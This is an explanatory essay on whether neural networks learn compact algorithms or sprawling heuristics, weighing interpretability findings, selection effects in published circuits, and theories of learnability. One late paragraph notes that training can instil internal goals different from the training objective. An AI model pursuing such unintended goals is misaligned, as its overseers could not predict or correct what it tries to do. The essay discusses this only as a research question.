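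Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a program inside a network, either. A memorised table and the trigonometric method can give the same answers to every sum, so the program can't just be the network's behaviour. Defining it by the weights is also difficult, because someone could gradually change the weights of a network that uses one procedure into those of a network that uses another, with no obvious point at which the procedure changed. Some supporters hope to get a definition from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that studies, among other things, the directions in which weights can move without affecting the output.

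### The microprocessor argument

The most natural objection is that trained networks usually look like a mess. Supporters of program synthesis answer with a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, the MOS 6502, while it ran old Atari games. They measured the activity of individual transistors and disabled transistors to see how this affected the games. This told them little about how the chip works, although its designers understood it completely.

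The chip runs programs, but a program's parts don't correspond to single transistors. One transistor may help to keep the score, draw a character and play a sound, so someone who studies only that transistor sees a jumble of functions. Supporters think that neurons look jumbled for the same reason, and that a network has something like its own instruction set, which researchers haven't yet learned to read.

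The chip example is a good reply to anyone who treats a language model's messiness as proof that it contains no program, but it gives no reason to believe that there is one. Jonas and Kording already knew that the chip ran programs, whereas nobody knows this about a language model. A network with random weights would look messy too, and the same argument could be used to defend the claim that it contains a hidden program.

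An Atari console reads each game's instructions from a cartridge outside the processor, so researchers could never have found them by studying the transistors alone. By contrast, whatever a neural network has learned is in its weights, all of which researchers can read.

Failed searches are evidence too. If finding a compact algorithm makes it more likely that networks generally contain them, then searching and not finding one must make it less likely, at least slightly. How much less depends on how reliably the tools find algorithms that are there. Suppose, for illustration, that one search in ten would succeed if compact algorithms were there, and none would if they weren't. Twenty independent failures would then be about eight times as likely if the algorithms were absent as if they were present. If only one search in a hundred would succeed, the failures would be only about 1.2 times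 as likely.

So the hypothesis can hardly be refuted unless its supporters commit to a success rate. They could estimate the rate by testing their tools on networks with known algorithms, such as those Sun and Toneva built from hand-written programs. If the tools recovered most of these algorithms but found few in ordinary trained networks of similar size, supporters could no longer convincingly blame the tools. They could still reply that trained networks use an even stranger kind of program, but no experiment could count against that claim.

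The same defender suggests that the clean results come from networks in which special constraints, such as heavy weight decay and few layers, happened to make the program readable. Others would say that the constraints created the simplicity. In the modular addition experiment, a network trained without weight decay got none of the unseen sums right, so weight decay did more than make an existing algorithm easier to read. The question is harder to settle for OpenAI's weight-sparse language models, because ordinary models might use the same procedures in a more tangled form.

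### A bag of heuristics

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 forum post, defends a strong version of the opposite position. Its subtitle claims that a bag of heuristics is all there is and all you need. The author holds that each layer contains many heuristics that people could interpret, that later layers use the results of earlier ones, and that a network generalises when it combines heuristics in ways that didn't occur in training. The author accepts that language models may search or plan, but expects them to use heuristics to do it.

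The author uses "all you need" to mean that developers can reach very powerful AI by training networks that learn more heuristics and better ways to combine them. Progress would then be uneven, with models that are very good at some things and still bad at others.

The post's most striking evidence is a study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found thousands of loose rules behind arithmetic in language models. The post's author had not expected this, because few tasks are more algorithmic than arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues have since found a small, orderly adder, which makes arithmetic a weaker example of a disorganised bag of rules.

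The two hypotheses are also closer than their names suggest. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* gives the example of a rule that strengthens a network's "dog" signal when it detects a dog's ears and snout. Supporters of program synthesis cite almost the same mechanism as evidence for programs, a dog-head detector in InceptionV1 that receives input from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The mechanism fits either label, because any program can be described as a bag of heuristics, with one heuristic per line, and vice versa.

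The post's author admits that a large enough bag of heuristics could reproduce anything, so some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable. The claim that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics is easier to test. The program synthesis hypothesis has a similar weakness, and one critic complained that it amounts to calling programs fancy curves. A supporter replied that fitting a straight line isn't program synthesis in any interesting sense, because a line-fitting method can only find lines. Deep learning searches a space that includes nearly every efficient program, and somehow tends to find simple ones.

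Counting bits makes the disagreement more definite. The author guesses that explaining one pass through a model, which produces one token, might take between a thousand and a million heuristics. Assuming each takes 100 bits to state, the explanation would be between 100,000 bits (four or five pages of text) and 100 million bits (about twenty books) long. Most people would call a model compact if the lower figure were right and the same few heuristics kept recurring, but probably not if every token needed twenty books of heuristics, many of them different each time.

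Some people dispute the hypothesis that models really reason when they write out their steps. But even if a bag of heuristics chooses each step, the steps together can follow a compact, general method, much as simple logic gates can run an elegant program. An account of how a model produces one token might therefore miss a short description of what it does over a thousand tokens.

Beckmann and Queloz take a more moderate position. They rank a model's mechanisms from memorised fragments up to circuits that capture a general principle. They ask which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, rather than where language models as a whole belong in the ranking. They think models differ from human thought in their "parallel exploitation of heterogeneous mechanisms". The difference may be one of degree, since people who know how to add any two numbers still recall 7 + 8 from memory.

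This account fits the evidence better than either of the extreme ones. With weak weight decay, one network learned the rule for addition and also memorised a list of wrong answers. Language models have both induction heads and rules that apply to only a few sums. But the account allows for every kind of mechanism without predicting how much of a model each kind explains, which is what the compact-pieces and rediscovery views disagree about.

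Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish crystallised understanding, which training has fixed in a network's weights, from fluid understanding, the ability to grasp a new principle while working on a new problem. The circuit for modular addition is entirely crystallised, because it can add but can't work out a different rule from examples. A theory of intelligence would have to explain fluid understanding, but the clearest circuits don't help much with that. Success on unfamiliar puzzles can show that a model has found a new rule, but not whether it used a short general procedure or a new combination of heuristics.

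### Whether anyone could avoid inscrutable networks

Some people in AI safety describe today's models as giant inscrutable matrices and wish developers had chosen a more readable kind of AI. If a readable alternative exists, the messiness of today's models is a fact about one technology and provides little evidence about intelligence in general. It would be a general truth about intelligence, though an inconvenient one, if every capable system had to be messy.

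The strongest reason to expect a mess everywhere is that the world is complicated. A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a forum post about the hope for a beautiful algorithm for intelligence, asked where such a system would store the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers wrote facts like this into the source code, the code would become very complicated. If they didn't, the code would need a learning algorithm to discover them. That algorithm might be short and readable, but what it produced could still be hard to understand, as happened with GPT-3.

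History also seems to favour networks, but it shows only that they are the easiest known route to intelligence, not that they are the only one. Intelligent animals all rely on huge numbers of connected neurons, and artificial networks quickly overtook the vision and translation systems that engineers had spent decades building by hand. But evolution works in small steps, so it may have missed designs that an engineer could reach, just as no animal has wheels even though they are a good way to move.

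A long description doesn't have to be inscrutable, though. If a vast team of programmers wrote a chatbot by hand, with a chess engine for chess, an algebra package for algebra and a giant list of facts, the program would be enormous, but people could read any part of it. Changing the entry that says penguins live in Antarctica to say that they live in Canada would move penguins from the chatbot's poems about Antarctica to its poems about Canada. The world's complexity explains why a knowledgeable system has to be long, but it doesn't explain superposition, or why the trained skull network of Kumar and colleagues was so much more tangled than the bred one.

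Even if interpretability researchers could translate a whole network into readable parts, which someone could in principle have built directly, it wouldn't follow that anyone could have found those parts without the network. For example, a network whose neurons turn negative sums into zero has an exact equivalent in the form of a decision tree, although the tree may be astronomically large. For many tasks, methods that build trees directly from data would never find it in practice.

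*Glass box learners want to be black box* gives a more mathematical reason to expect complicated contents. Its author thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would grow into something that looks like noise as it learned. One supporting argument is Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. For example, a predictor that can learn any sequence produced by a program of up to a million bits must be roughly a million bits long itself. Solomonoff induction is exempt from this limit only because no computer can run it.

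Legg's theorem covers every possible sequence up to a given complexity. The real world may contain only some of them, so a shorter predictor could still do well in practice. But the theorem also shows that a short theory can describe complicated systems, because it is a short, exact result about all computable predictors and implies that the powerful ones are complicated.

The same post points out that a perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, since any remaining pattern would allow further compression. A mind that had perfectly compressed its knowledge would also look random to an outsider. This probably explains only some of the mess in current networks, which are far from perfectly compressed. The smaller circuits in sparse models suggest much waste, and the structureless noise in small transformers seems to do nothing useful.

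Another argument in the post concerns the limit of intelligence, the subject of Ngo's second hypothesis. Blum's speedup theorem shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every algorithm that solves them, another is much faster. According to a commenter, the faster versions save time by replacing long computations with stored answers that no general method could have worked out. The theorem shows that a well-defined problem can lack a best solution, and that better solutions can keep getting longer. But these problems are artificial, so it doesn't show that "perfect rationality" is meaningless.

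### When the compactness belongs to the task

Trigonometry suits modular addition because the numbers go round in a circle. Sines and cosines in the network are therefore evidence about addition, and perhaps not about intelligence. Networks trained on XOR or shuffles instead used different mechanisms, as the task-structure view predicts.

It can also account for much of the agreement between different systems. The early layers of image networks contain detectors for edges at particular angles, and cells in the visual cortex of monkeys respond in a very similar way. Networks and monkeys both have to make sense of images of the same world, and detecting edges is a good first step. That could explain the resemblance, which supporters of program synthesis find impressive because gradient descent and evolution are very different processes.

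A finding is less open to this objection if the mechanism helps with many unrelated tasks. Induction heads qualify because they can continue any repeated sequence. So does the adder in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model uses for months as well as ordinary numbers. Belief updating is the most general, though the evidence comes mostly from small networks. The planning network for Sokoban is a borderline case because it combines a general idea with the rules of one game.

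A supporter of the task-structure view could explain even induction heads and Bayes' rule by pointing to the training data. Text often repeats itself, so induction heads help to predict it, and Bayes' rule is the right answer to a problem about uncertainty. Such an explanation is available for any trained network, since every one has some task. But the more general the task, the less the explanation weakens the finding. A mechanism that suits almost any kind of prediction would belong in a theory of intelligence even if the task had determined its form.

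In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) look for a theory in the structure that learnable tasks share. They compare the state of AI with the study of electricity between Volta's battery and Maxwell's equations, when people could build useful devices without a theory. Their main candidate for a law is sparse compositionality. A function has this property if it can be built from small parts that each take only a few inputs. They derive it from the theory of computation, since any function a computer can calculate efficiently has this form.

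The principle would explain how learning is possible with a huge number of inputs. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε, a standard kind of method needs at least roughly

n ≈ ε^(−d/r)

adjustable numbers, where r measures how smooth the function is. With an error of 0.1 and r = 1, ten inputs require about 10 billion numbers. A picture with a million pixels would require 10 to the power of a million, which is hopeless. Networks recognise pictures with far fewer, so the functions they learn must have some special structure.

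Checking whether a black-and-white picture has an odd number of white pixels shows how much composition can save. For a million pixels, a table of answers would need 2 to the power of a million entries. But a program can go through the pixels one at a time, tracking whether the count so far is odd or even, which takes about a million steps with two inputs each.

If Poggio and Gabrieli are right, the task-structure objection becomes the start of a theory. Compact mechanisms would still reflect their tasks, but all learnable tasks would share a structure that one short principle could describe. They call this structure, sparse compositionality, a property of the environment, so their theory would be about both the world and the minds that learn from it.

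The principle supports the rediscovery view less than it first seems to. It limits how many inputs each part has, and efficient computation keeps the number of parts from growing exponentially, so a network doesn't need an impossibly large table. But there can still be an enormous number of parts, which makes the principle compatible with a very large bag of heuristics. A list of a million unrelated exceptions satisfies it, and so does the patchwork of board patterns in Othello-GPT.

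It also leaves open how training finds the right parts. To explain this, Poggio and Gabrieli propose a second principle, genericity, which they call more conjectural. They suggest that the functions people care about contain simple signals, such as a noticeable linear trend, that guide gradient descent towards a solution.

The pixel-counting function has no such signal. If the pictures are random, someone who knows every pixel except one still can't tell whether the total is odd, so a network that uses only some of the pixels does no better than guessing. Modular addition is a milder case. One number alone gives no information about the answer, but the two together determine it, and the equations in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* show how training can pick up a signal from their product.

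Genericity would be a useful part of a theory if researchers could measure it for a new task and use it to predict whether networks will learn that task. It would then explain what can be learned and how hard it is to learn. This explanation would be narrower than a theory of intelligence, but it would apply to many tasks, unlike the formula for modular addition.

### How much one compact circuit should change anyone's mind

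The value of a compact circuit as evidence depends partly on how researchers found it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of the mechanisms in trained networks are compact if the rediscovery view is right, and 20% if the compact-pieces view is right. A researcher picks a mechanism at random, works out what it does, and finds that it is compact. This result is four times as likely under the rediscovery view, so someone who had thought the two views equally probable should now give the rediscovery view a probability of 80%.

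Now suppose that researchers recognise and publish only compact mechanisms. Every published mechanism will then be compact whichever view is right, so another published example gives no reason to favour either view. The next table shows some intermediate cases, assuming that researchers publish every compact mechanism they examine.

| Share of messy mechanisms published | Published mechanisms that are compact: rediscovery view | Published mechanisms that are compact: compact-pieces view | Ratio |
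|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 4.0 to 1 |
| 50% | 89% | 33% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10% | 98% | 71% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The difference grows as findings accumulate. Ten independent compact mechanisms would multiply the odds by about a million if researchers published everything and by about 23 if they published a tenth of the messy mechanisms, but would leave the odds unchanged if they published none of the messy ones. Findings from dozens of studies of modular addition are not independent, so they count for much less than the same number of findings from unrelated tasks.

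Researchers also often choose to study tasks with a known short solution because these are easier to analyse. Both views would lead us to expect a compact mechanism in a small network that adds on a circle, so the ratio for that network may be close to 1 to 1 even before anyone decides what to publish.

Selection can favour the heuristics view as well as the rediscovery view. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* warns of a streetlight effect: researchers find more simple heuristics than complex data structures because simple heuristics are easier to find. The author accepts that this inflates the evidence for the post's thesis. Small mechanisms of any kind are easier to recognise, whether textbook formulas or local rules. Researchers might miss an elegant but intricate algorithm for the same reason they might miss a real mess.

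Data on failures would restore much of the evidence's force. If researchers chose 20 mechanisms at random in advance and reported every result, finding 12 compact ones would favour the rediscovery view by 256 to 1, using the same illustrative numbers. Finding ten would leave the odds unchanged, and finding eight would favour the compact-pieces view by 256 to 1.

These figures assume that researchers recognise every compact mechanism they examine. If they recognise only half, the expected share of successes falls to 40% on the rediscovery view and 10% on the compact-pieces view. Ten successes out of 20 would then favour the rediscovery view by about 18,000 to 1. The microprocessor argument is therefore legitimate here, because poor tools make failures less significant. But unless someone measures how poor the tools are, the same ten successes can be neutral or overwhelming evidence, depending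 on what a reader assumes.

A few studies already report failure rates. Singh and colleagues reported them for neurons in Othello-GPT, and Lindsey and colleagues for the prompts they tried to trace. These rates are more useful than a single clean circuit, but they measure how much researchers could interpret, not how short the description is, and hundreds of separate decision trees are still a long description. Lindsey and colleagues' prompts also weren't a random sample.

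A better study would draw tokens at random from ordinary text and try to explain the model's prediction for each one. It would report each explanation's length in bits, the remaining error, and how much the explanations had in common. If the total length levelled off as the researchers added more tokens, that would favour the rediscovery view. Steady growth would favour the compact-pieces view, provided most of the new material described procedures and not just facts.

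### A short theory of learners with long contents

Researchers might end up with a short theory of how networks learn but no short description of any capable network. Biology is already in this position. The Price equation is exact and fits on one line, but nobody can deduce the anatomy of a kidney from it. Whether such a result would vindicate realism about rationality depends on what people wanted from the theory.

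That outcome would count against realism as Ngo's original essay words it, because intelligence would have turned out to resemble fitness more than momentum. Ngo's main critic never expected a theory to predict the contents of one particular mind, so he would draw the opposite conclusion.

The outcome would also matter differently to people with different jobs. Someone investigating why a particular model gave a dangerous answer would share Ngo's complaint about evolutionary theory and better birds. A theory of training would describe the kind of structure to look for, but they would still have to examine the model.

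Developers would benefit more, because they choose the learning rule and the data. They are like someone who can redesign evolution, which was the critic's answer to the complaint about birds. Rohin Shah's test of whether a theory is precise enough to build on seems the right one for them. The equations that predicted the patterns for XOR before training would pass it on a very small scale, but the principle that learnable functions have parts would not pass it alone.

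The findings are less encouraging for people who hope that an elegant theory will make AI safe. *Glass box learners want to be black box* points out that a transformer's training objective, predicting the next token, is already simple and exactly known. This doesn't settle what a trained model will try to do, because training can produce different goals inside the model. The author suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem. A commenter was slightly more hopeful and thought that understanding an algorithm could at least rule out particular failures, but acknowledged that others would remain. For instance, a system with tightly bounded probabilities wouldn't fall for someone's promise of a minuscule chance at an enormous reward.

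What the long contents consist of also matters. One participant in the debate over inscrutable networks guessed that an agent's policy, the part that chooses what to do, is simple compared with its model of the world. If so, most of the length would be facts, such as those about tyres and capital cities, and the rediscovery view would need little change, because its supporters never expected a short rule for those. If the methods for using the facts are also long and varied, only the view's theory of learning would remain. Llama's arithmetic may contain both facts and methods, because the unexplained step from 14 to February could be a short list of months or a general rule.
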